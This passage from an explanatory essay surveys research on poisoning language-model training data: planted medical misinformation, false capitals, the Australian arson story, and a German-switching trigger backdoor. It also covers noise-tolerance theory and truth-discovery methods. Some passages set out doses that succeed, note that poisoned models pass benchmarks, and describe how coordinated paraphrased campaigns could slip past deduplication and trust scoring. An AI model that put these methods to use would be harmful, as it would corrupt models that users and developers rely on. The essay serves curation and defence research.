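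Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known experiment on false facts, a study of medical misinformation, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the dataset was the Pile, an older public corpus. The researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with this misinformation. Models trained on the result repeated more misinformation on those topics and also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had left alone.

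The team then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give the error rate for a clean model, so it's hard to tell how much of that 7% came from the planted articles. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says the risk of medical harm was significantly greater. The poisoned models also did as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

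For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles. That is 160 times as many documents as in Souly and colleagues' result, because the medical estimate assumes that the number of articles needed grows with the corpus.

In the imaginary corpus of 10 billion documents, 0.001% would be 100,000 documents if all were about the same length. The 10,000 false pages are a tenth of that before filtering, and the 100 left afterwards are a thousandth. None of these experiments found damage at shares this small. The filter therefore hardly seems necessary if the harm depends on the share of false text, but if it depends on the number of false documents, the filter may decide whether an attack succeeds.

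Neither measure accounts for how much accurate text exists on the subject. A hundred false pages about a common painkiller should have little effect on a model that also trains on perhaps a million accurate ones, but a hundred about a rare drug with only 20 accurate pages could determine what the model states.

### Poisoning a model that has already learned the truth

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the balance of true and false statements in training text. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 questions, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. The text imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other styles. For each question, some of the text gave the right answer and the rest gave the same plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the French capital.

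When 10% of the statements were false, the models favoured the planted answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50%, they favoured it in 27% to 33%. At 90% and above, the rate passed 55% in models of every size and peaked at about 64% in the largest. The abstract gives the 55% figure for any share of false statements from 50% upward, but the results section doesn't support that. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly switched from one definite answer to another instead of becoming less certain.

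When true and false statements appeared in equal numbers, the models still favoured the planted false answer less than a third of the time, probably because they had already learned the right one. But when all the statements were false, preferences visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens. Churina and colleagues also found that preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, the opposite of what one might expect if repetition in the original corpus protected common facts.

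These amounts don't apply directly to pretraining. Ten per cent of the imaginary corpus would be a billion false documents. In continued pretraining or fine-tuning, false text can be a large part of what the model trains on, it comes at the end of training, and the developer may show it several times. In pretraining, a false page is mixed in with trillions of tokens, and plenty of clean text usually follows it.

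Later training can weaken the effect of earlier text. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch to German when it saw a trigger, and found that further clean training gradually weakened this behavior. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean instructions, about 40% of the planted preference remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the 709-million-parameter model. On the other hand, a model early in pretraining has no settled knowledge for a falsehood to displace, so adding false text late in training could also overstate how much a new model needs.

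A developer therefore has good reason to be much stricter about fine-tuning data than about pretraining data. A hundred bad passages would be a tiny part of pretraining but could be a substantial part of a fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning sets are also small enough for people to check claim by claim.

### From false answers to false decisions

Most tests of planted facts ask the model about the fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested how models used it. They gave extra training to two identical copies of each of eight models. One copy was trained on false statements about a set of countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The other was trained on the same number of true statements, in the same places. Any consistent difference between the copies should come from the false content and not from the extra training.

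They tested each copy with a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A simple program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program never shows the model the full board, and the model's training included no examples of the game. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the pick. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

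In the direct test, Tian and Rizoiu gave the model the start of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities of the true and planted cities. The table shows the results after 1,000 extra statements per country.

| Model | Planted capital favoured in direct test | Planted capital picked in game, after true → false training | Correct picks in game, after true → false training |
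|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
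| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The planted capital won between 95.8% and 100% of the direct tests, but the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Anyone who judged these models by their answers would have greatly overestimated how often the models would act on the false fact.

Part of the gap comes from the game's design. The program can pick the planted city only if at least two or three of the four answers that separate it from the true city match the planted one. When the model's answers fit partly one city and partly the other, the program may pick a third city. This also explains why accuracy fell by more than the false picks rose. Gemma lost 26.4 points of accuracy, while its picks of the planted capital rose by 10.3, so most of the extra wrong picks were cities nobody had planted.

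The experiment used very high proportions of false text. For the two smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens. The experiment shows how an absorbed falsehood can spread from a model's answers to its decisions, but not how much false web text would be needed to cause this.

### Why a correct answer doesn't clear a model

At half the dose, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a factual test would have passed those cases. But the same cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pick changed from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two copies trained on true statements with different random seeds differed in this way in only about 3 games on average for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

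A direct test records which answer comes first but not by how much. Among the facts that the smallest model still got right, the true capital led by an average of 18.4 on a logarithmic scale after true training, a factor of about 100 million per token. After false training, it led by 0.15, a factor of about 1.16. Both models pass the test, but a slight change in the question could be enough to change the second model's answer. Broad benchmarks are no better at exposing the damage. Qwen3.5 9B scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU after training on a false capital than after true training.

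Retraining a model on true statements can correct its answers without correcting its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about selected countries with false ones, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the true statements. The model favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its decisions in a game were 10.8% accurate, slightly below chance. A model that had not learned from the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

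The corrected model rarely picked the planted city. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, and it did badly even on questions whose answer was the same for both capitals. It had played well before the correction, so this is hard to describe as an old false belief coming back. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Llama and Gemma lost the ability to make decisions after correction even without poisoning, so we can't tell from those runs what poisoning did. The severe failure appeared in all three runs of one small model, and it is too early to expect it everywhere.

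### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model (Qwen3.5 in the main text, Qwen2.5 1.5B in the appendix) on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false version had 100 passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

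They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and those ten accounted for 13 of the 15 assertions. The number varied between the three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions.

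Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, and one briefing stated that "13 people were arrested for arson". A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed most of the false accounts.

To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the models the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied each separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with 183. Passages that described charges led to no such claims with either number. Checking only the figures against the police report would therefore have missed the problem in the most damaging passages.

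The false number also affected decisions after the model had mostly stopped repeating it. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure is below both, so a reply above either threshold was wrong on that check. Between an early and a late point in training, replies giving the false number, 183, fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The neutral models also got 68 of 96 wrong, so the posts explain only part of this. The corrected models got 48 of 96 wrong. None of the models gave the true figure at the end.

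### Beliefs that the text never states

All these experiments used text that stated the false claim somewhere, so a perfect fact-checker could have found it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up a belief from text that hardly ever states it. It covered six beliefs about oneself that cognitive therapists use to explain how people react: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, a language model wrote 343 short replies to everyday events. If a bus is late, for example, someone who feels incapable might say they must have misread the timetable again. At most 1.2% of the replies contained words that named the belief.

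Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on replies that reflected one belief at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six responses to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as how to cope with an event or explain why it happened, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the starting rate of 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't produce this shift. Training on the half of the sentences from which the belief was hardest to infer produced a smaller shift.

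The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues compared models trained to see themselves as incapable with models trained to see themselves as capable, using factual questions that both could answer. When "I don't know" was an option, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Presenting the training sentences as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples reduced the spread of the belief, but by no more than half.

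These beliefs are about the self rather than medicines or bushfires, and the replies made up the whole fine-tuning set, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred pages in a pretraining corpus could teach a false fact without stating it. Still, it shows that checking individual sentences for false claims isn't always enough. "I must have misread the timetable" may be true, and a fact-checker would have no reason to remove it.

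Wu and colleagues recommend auditing first-person training data for the beliefs it expresses as well as its content. To catch false claims about the world, a curator would have to check what each page assumes. For example, a recipe's writer might add an ingredient to prevent cancer but not mention the reason, which leaves the curator no medical claim to look up.

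## Random errors and coherent errors: when training filters by itself

Most experiments with planted falsehoods repeat one false answer many times, such as Marseille for the capital of France. Much of the false text on the web is less consistent. People mistype dates, misremember names and get sums wrong, but they rarely all make the same mistake. These random errors follow no common rule and so disagree with one another. Training can cancel out many of them, so a model can end up more accurate than the text it learned from. Coherent errors, which follow one rule or story and so support one another, mostly survive training.

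### Five sources or one

Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge opened before 1900. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If five independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such sources, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if four of the five copied their answer from the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. The copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the reader always sees five sources agree.

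The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it requires that each voter be right more than half the time and that their chances of being right be independent. The majority's chance of being right then approaches 100% as the group grows. If the voters are usually wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. Five independent sources that are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 32% of the time.

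Independence is the harder condition to meet. Sources that have never copied from each other can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, training or a way of describing the subject. Two doctors in the 1970s who had never met could both blame ulcers on stress because they had read similar textbooks.

Shared causes of error limit how accurate a majority can become as more sources are added. Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each source has a 70% chance of answering them correctly. On the remaining fifth, every source relies on the same misleading record, and the chance drops to 20%. Each source is right 60% of the time overall, and the majority of five sources is right about 68% of the time. With thousands of sources, however, the majority is right on almost all the straightforward questions and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so its accuracy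 levels off at 80%. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that very large groups are infallible.

A corpus has the same problem on a larger scale. Adding more pages helps with mistakes that people make independently, but not with a mistake that most of the pages share.

### The share of right answers and the commonest answer

As the toy calculation with the apples showed, training for low loss pushes a language model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, so the majority answer doesn't get all the probability. Whether the model then answers correctly depends on how it picks an answer and on whether the wrong texts repeat the same error.

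Suppose 40% of the texts on some question give the right answer and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 10%. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it will be right 40% of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will be right every time, even though most of the texts are wrong. But if the wrong texts all give the same answer, that answer has a probability of 60%, and a model that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong every time.

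Developers can also choose something in between by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the most probable answers even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales them all to add up to 1.

| How the model picks its answer | Right answers if the wrong texts disagree | Right answers if the wrong texts agree |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the learned probabilities | 40% | 40% |
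| At random, at temperature 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Always the most probable answer | 100% | 0% |

The share of correct texts is 40% throughout, but the most common answer (the mode) changes. At a lower temperature, a model gives the most common answer more often, rather than matching each answer's share of the training texts. This improves its answers when errors are random and makes them worse when errors agree. The same effect allows some models to outperform every teacher they imitate.

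This kind of filtering needs several texts on the same question. If only one page in the corpus gives a person's birthday and the page is wrong, the corpus has no correct date to outweigh the error. A learner can do better when the answers follow a rule, because texts about other questions then provide evidence too.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many random errors such a learner can cope with. In one of their examples, a new customs officer wants a rule for recognising smugglers. The officer sees many travellers and is told after each search whether the traveller was smuggling. Some verdicts are wrong, because searchers miss a hidden package or someone plants one in an innocent person's luggage. Each verdict is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.

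No rule will fit all the verdicts, so the officer should pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest. To see why, take a rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a verdict either when the rule is wrong and the verdict is right, or when the rule is right and the verdict is wrong. The overall rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If 40% of verdicts are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them, and a rule that misjudges a tenth of travellers disagrees with 42%. With enough examples, the officer can detect that gap of two percentage points. The gap shrinks as the error rate η approaches one half, where the verdicts contain no information. Above one half, the opposite of the correct rule would fit the verdicts better than the correct rule does.

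Angluin and Laird's proof also gives a number of examples that is always enough. With N candidate rules, a tolerated error rate of ε and a tolerated chance of failure of δ, it is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For a million candidate rules, an error rate of 10% and a 2% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,200 examples if 20% of the verdicts are wrong, 92,000 if 40% are, and 9.2 million if 49% are. With no wrong verdicts, a simpler formula gives fewer than 180. Random errors therefore increase the number of examples needed but don't make learning impossible.

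A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so all the wrong verdicts on a given traveller are the same. The errors still cancel out across travellers because no rule accounts for them. The proof depends on this lack of a pattern, and also assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and that the learner can search through them. Angluin and Laird show that finding the best-fitting rule can take an impractical amount of computing.

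The limit is much lower when someone chooses the errors to mislead. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) considered an adversary who can replace a fraction of the examples with anything, knows the correct rule and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the adversary controls ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples. For 90% accuracy, that threshold is about 9%.

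In their proof, two different truths produce identical data. Suppose two theories about wild mushrooms agree on every common species but differ on two rare ones. In one theory the grey mushroom is edible and the brown one is poisonous, and in the other the reverse is true. If the grey one is edible, 1,000 honest reports of edible mushrooms might include 900 about common species and 100 about grey ones. The adversary adds 100 false reports of edible brown mushrooms. If the brown one were edible instead, the adversary would add 100 false reports about grey ones, and the learner would see the same 1,100 reports. The adversary can do the same with reports of poisonous mushrooms. More data of the same kind won't help, and a learner that picks the wrong theory will misjudge a tenth of the edible mushrooms it meets.

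A learner can still tolerate a small share of malicious errors. Kearns and Li show that, when the number of candidate rules is finite, picking a rule with close to the fewest disagreements works as long as the adversary controls less than ε/4 of a large enough set of examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, a 2025 theory paper, still treats it as well known that random errors are tolerable at any rate clearly below one half, while the rate of adversarial errors essentially sets a minimum for the learner's own error rate.

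These limits concern average error over all the questions a learner faces, and a low average can hide serious damage to one subject. If an adversary controls 1% of a corpus, the theory allows for an overall error rate of around 1%, but all of those errors could concern one rare drug. Honest mistakes can do the same damage, because if a hundred people copy one about the drug, their pages will all repeat the same error, just as an adversary's would.

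### Ordinary networks with very bad labels

Angluin and Laird's learner searches through rules, which isn't how neural networks learn. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested whether standard networks could also cope with random errors. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by luck, so at the highest ratio the correct digit received about 11 labels in every 101, and each wrong digit received about 10. The best network still classified 91% of new images correctly, compared with about 40% for a much simpler, single-layer network.

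The test counted only each network's top choice, so the right digit needed only a tiny lead. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. They attribute this to random labels pushing a network's parameters in different directions and roughly canceling out, which leaves a small but consistent push from the correct labels.

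The networks needed more correct examples as the noise increased. With ten random labels per clean one, 2,000 clean labels were enough for 90% accuracy, but with 50 they needed 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that nobody chose the errors to mislead them.

### Right and wrong mathematics

A language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of picking from ten labels as a digit classifier does. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training on text also favours correct answers over random errors in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

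In one problem, the model has to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, one step contains a plausible slip, which might lead to 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the same false rule is applied to every problem of a given type. The rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

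Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution his program could have generated for the same problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

Half the solutions in the corpus were correct, so a model that copied the frequencies would score 50%. A higher score means that training gave the correct answer more probability than its frequency in the corpus.

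The correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0% for the largest model in the main experiment, which had 86 million parameters. Smaller models showed no such advantage. Against the main coherent rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, so training didn't filter those errors out. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall below 50% to length, because the coherent wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

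He repeated the test on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, right or wrong. The table shows the correct solution's share in both corpora.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions per problem | Random errors, one solution per problem | Coherent errors, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
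| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A small model can score low in the first column without favouring errors, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, even if its training data contained none. On a similar corpus with no wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter model but only 64.1% for one with 3.5 million. On the second corpus, the advantage began at 12 million parameters, so the size at which filtering starts depends on the data.

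The advantage also held when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct one a 20% share. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems where the right and wrong solutions had the same length. These figures come from only two training runs, but they suggest that a model does more than reproduce the proportions in its corpus.

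Coherent errors gave the opposite result. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the smallest model assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. The false rule was in the majority, and comparing two answers by probability exaggerates a majority, just as picking the most probable answer does.

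The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Some of this gap can arise without filtering, because a correct answer can be the most common one when the wrong answers differ from one another.

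### Why the first results looked stronger

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper reported a larger effect, based on the usual test for such experiments, which compares how probable a model finds the correct solution and one wrong solution. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of these comparisons.

A model can win such comparisons without favouring the truth at all. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong answers. The correct answer wins every comparison because it is ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, although the model has only copied the frequencies. Adding the wrong answers' probabilities together removes this advantage. The effect Krestnikov measured was 37.4 points above 50% in pairwise comparisons, 27.6 when he calculated the correct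 solution's share against the single wrong solution in the corpus, and 9.0 when he included all the possible wrong solutions.

As a result, he withdrew three claims: that models of every size favour the correct answer, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that models resist a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The third claim was the basis for the "compression" in the title. The idea was that a short correct rule takes up little of a model's limited capacity, but the model has to memorise random errors one by one, so training favours the rule.

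Two experiments had seemed to support the compression explanation. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten, and the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose by 32 percentage points. But its share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other, he made a single false rule more complicated by increasing the number of constants it used from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he compared it with one wrong solution, but fell to 51.3% when he included all the wrong solutions. The models had become worse at predicting which wrong answer would appear, and in the pairwise comparisons this looked like a preference for the truth. Neither experiment measures compression, so Krestnikov now treats it as the motivation for the work.

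The second experiment also had an exception to the finding on coherent errors. The false rule with only one constant was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution's share stayed above 50% at every model size, ranging from 55.6% to 63.0%. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule allow training to filter it.

### Errors that look random but are predictable

The wrong answers in a corpus can vary widely and still follow a pattern. Krestnikov tested this with multiplication problems whose wrong answers were off by one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, if that number ended in 7, the answer might always be 3 too high. In harder versions, the amount depended on two or three digits, and in another the pattern was too hard for any of the models to learn. He compared all of these using the same set of possible wrong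 answers, problems of equal length, and models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters | Correct answer's share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By two digits | 49.2% | Not tested |
| By three digits | 48.8% | Not tested |
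| By a pattern no model learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The correct answer lost its advantage only when the models could predict the errors. Errors that depended on a single digit even pushed its overall share of the probability below 50%. In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, however, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the probability that it shared with the wrong answer in the corpus, so the low overall share doesn't show that the models had switched to the false system. They may have been less confident in the correct answer and spread more probability over other wrong ones. The corpora also contained different problems, so some models may have learned the multiplication better than others.

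Even so, predictability seems to matter more than variety. This fits Souly and colleagues' result, since their trigger phrase made the gibberish easy to predict.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence for filtering in text comes mostly from one preprint by a single author, Krestnikov. Its largest models have about 3 billion parameters and trained on less than one full pass through their data. Model design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the correct answer a share of 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of about the same size. Krestnikov makes no claims about the models that companies deploy.

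Almost all the evidence also concerns mathematics. In a test on Wikipedia text, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, and the original paragraph was more probable than the altered one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. This fits the finding that coherent errors survive. He couldn't run a fair test with random replacements because there were too many possible wrong versions to add up.

Mathematics is probably an easy case for filtering. A model can apply the correct rule it learns from one problem to the next, and random errors don't fit that rule. Birthdays and many other facts about people and places follow no such rule, so a wrong date fits as well as the right one, and the model can tell them apart only by how often each appears.

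Facts have other kinds of links, so a false claim about when a bridge opened may conflict with newspaper reports, tickets and maps. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, adding steps that checked the false rule's results against other mathematics raised the share of pairs in which the smallest model favoured the correct solution from 47.2% to 70.9%. For the 86-million-parameter model, the share rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. This suggests that contact with independent facts can weaken a coherent falsehood, but he used only the pairwise measure, which had given him misleading results before.

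Random errors weaken the first premise of the case for curation, that models reproduce what they read, without refuting it. Training on a wrong date still makes the model slightly more likely to give that date, but its most probable answer can stay correct even when most of the texts are wrong. The premise is much stronger for coherent errors, where the model tends to follow the majority and training does little to favour the truth if true and false texts are equally common. O'Brien and colleagues' false biology documents may have worked poorly because their errors didn't agree with one another.

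### Which real misinformation is coherent

Errors from typing, misread handwriting and faulty memory are mostly random, at least until someone copies them. A wrong birth date in a popular reference work can spread to hundreds of pages and become a coherent error without anyone intending to deceive.

Popular misconceptions are coherent from the start. People who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck nearly all agree that it lasts seven years, and this kind of agreement is why TruthfulQA could catch models that imitate popular misconceptions. Outdated expert opinion is also coherent, and the most respected sources of its day often support it. In 1975, for example, most medical textbooks would have said that stress causes ulcers.

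Conspiracy theories are harder to classify because their errors can be random or coherent depending on what the user asks. Supporters may name different culprits for the same event, so their answers to "Who did it?" could cancel out. But they all agree that the official account is false, so their answers to "Is the official account true?" reinforce one another.

The Australian arson story shows the same mixture. The number of arrests varied between the models' answers, but the claim of arson arrests recurred, so a check for agreement on details might have classed the answers as random noise.

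Deliberate campaigns have the strongest reason to be coherent, since their organisers want everyone to believe the same thing. Krestnikov points out that coordinated errors would get past filters that rely on errors being diverse. Curators who have to choose should therefore worry more about claims that many pages repeat than about scattered errors.

Removing duplicates helps with this, even though it doesn't check for truth. It reduces a hundred identical copies of a page to one, which brings the corpus closer to a set of independent sources. It works much less well when the copies are worded differently. If a campaign uses a language model to rewrite one false claim a thousand times, nearly all of the pages can pass a duplicate filter, and they all still support the same answer.

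## Learning which sources to trust

If a learner counts every page equally, a thousand pages that repeat a false claim will outweigh a hundred that give the true one. But the learner can also check each site's other claims against the rest of the corpus. If a site is often wrong where many independent sources agree, the learner can give all its claims less weight.

The catch is that the learner has to know which claims are true to judge the sources, and it is relying on the sources to find that out. Truth discovery, a family of methods from database research, starts with a guess and improves it:

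1. Give every source the same trust.
2. Score each claim by the trust of the sources that make it.
3. Rescore each source by the average score of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

### Four guidebooks and three bridges

Suppose four guidebooks give opening years for three bridges, and guides A and B are right every time.

| Bridge | Guide A | Guide B | Guide C | Guide D |
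|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1890 | 1890 | 1890 | 1871 |
| South | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1911 |
| Mill | 1925 | 1925 | 1931 | 1931 |

In a simple version of the method, a claim's score is the share of total trust held by the sources that support it. If all the sources are trusted equally, 1890 and 1902 score 0.75 each, D's dates for those bridges score 0.25, and the two dates for the Mill Bridge tie at 0.5. A, B and C then each average (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, and D averages 0.33.

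In the second round, the sources that support 1925 hold 1.33 of the 2.33 units of trust, or 57%. A simple count was tied on the Mill Bridge, but D's mistakes about the other bridges reduce its trust and put 1925 ahead. After more rounds, 1925's share levels off at about 65% and D's trust at 0.16.

Now suppose two websites copy guide D word for word. The dates for the North and South bridges are then tied three to three, and 1931 leads four to two for the Mill Bridge. After one round, D and its copies each have a trust of 0.56, against 0.44 for A and B. The lead grows with each round until D's dates for the North and South bridges have 68% of the trust. D ends up at 0.73 and the two accurate guides at 0.27. The extra rounds make the result worse because the method strengthens whichever group is ahead at the start.

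An external check can undo much of the damage. If a dated photograph proves that the North Bridge opened in 1890, and the method holds that claim at 100%, the correct date for the South Bridge recovers to 75% and the dates for the Mill Bridge return to a tie. This happens because the photograph lowers the method's trust in every source that got the North Bridge wrong, even though it shows nothing about the South Bridge.

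### Truth discovery on the web

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied this method to the web at Google. They treated facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and defined a source's accuracy A as the probability that a value it gives is correct. On a question with n possible wrong answers, each source contributes a vote of

ln(nA / (1 − A)),

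and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to the sum of its votes. With ten wrong answers, a source that is right 60% of the time has a vote of 2.7, and one that picks an answer at random has a vote of 0.

In their worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6, the votes add up to 10.8 for American and 5.4 for Kenyan, so the correct answer has a probability of 99.5%. The formula assumes that the pages are independent. If four more sites copied the Kenyan claim, its votes would add up to 16.2, and the false answer would have a probability of about 99.5%.

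At web scale, software has to extract the facts, and extraction errors are far more common than factual errors on the pages. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the reliability of both their 16 extraction programs and the sites. They could score 5.6 million websites from 2.8 billion extracted triples.

They checked 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, a measure of a page's prominence based on the links to it. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A site's record therefore adds information about its accuracy that its popularity doesn't provide.

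Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films keeps stating that the films are in Hindi. A propagandist could exploit this by surrounding one false claim with hundreds of correct birth dates.

External facts also helped Dong and colleagues. When they set each site's starting trust using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every site at 0.8, the average squared error of their probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This probably overstates the benefit, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used for scoring. They left the problem of copying between sources open because the methods for detecting it did not yet work on billions of sources.

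### Can ordinary training teach a model whom to trust?

Nobody builds this procedure into a language model, which only learns to predict text. However, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training can have a similar effect. The paper describes its result as the first unambiguous demonstration of this.

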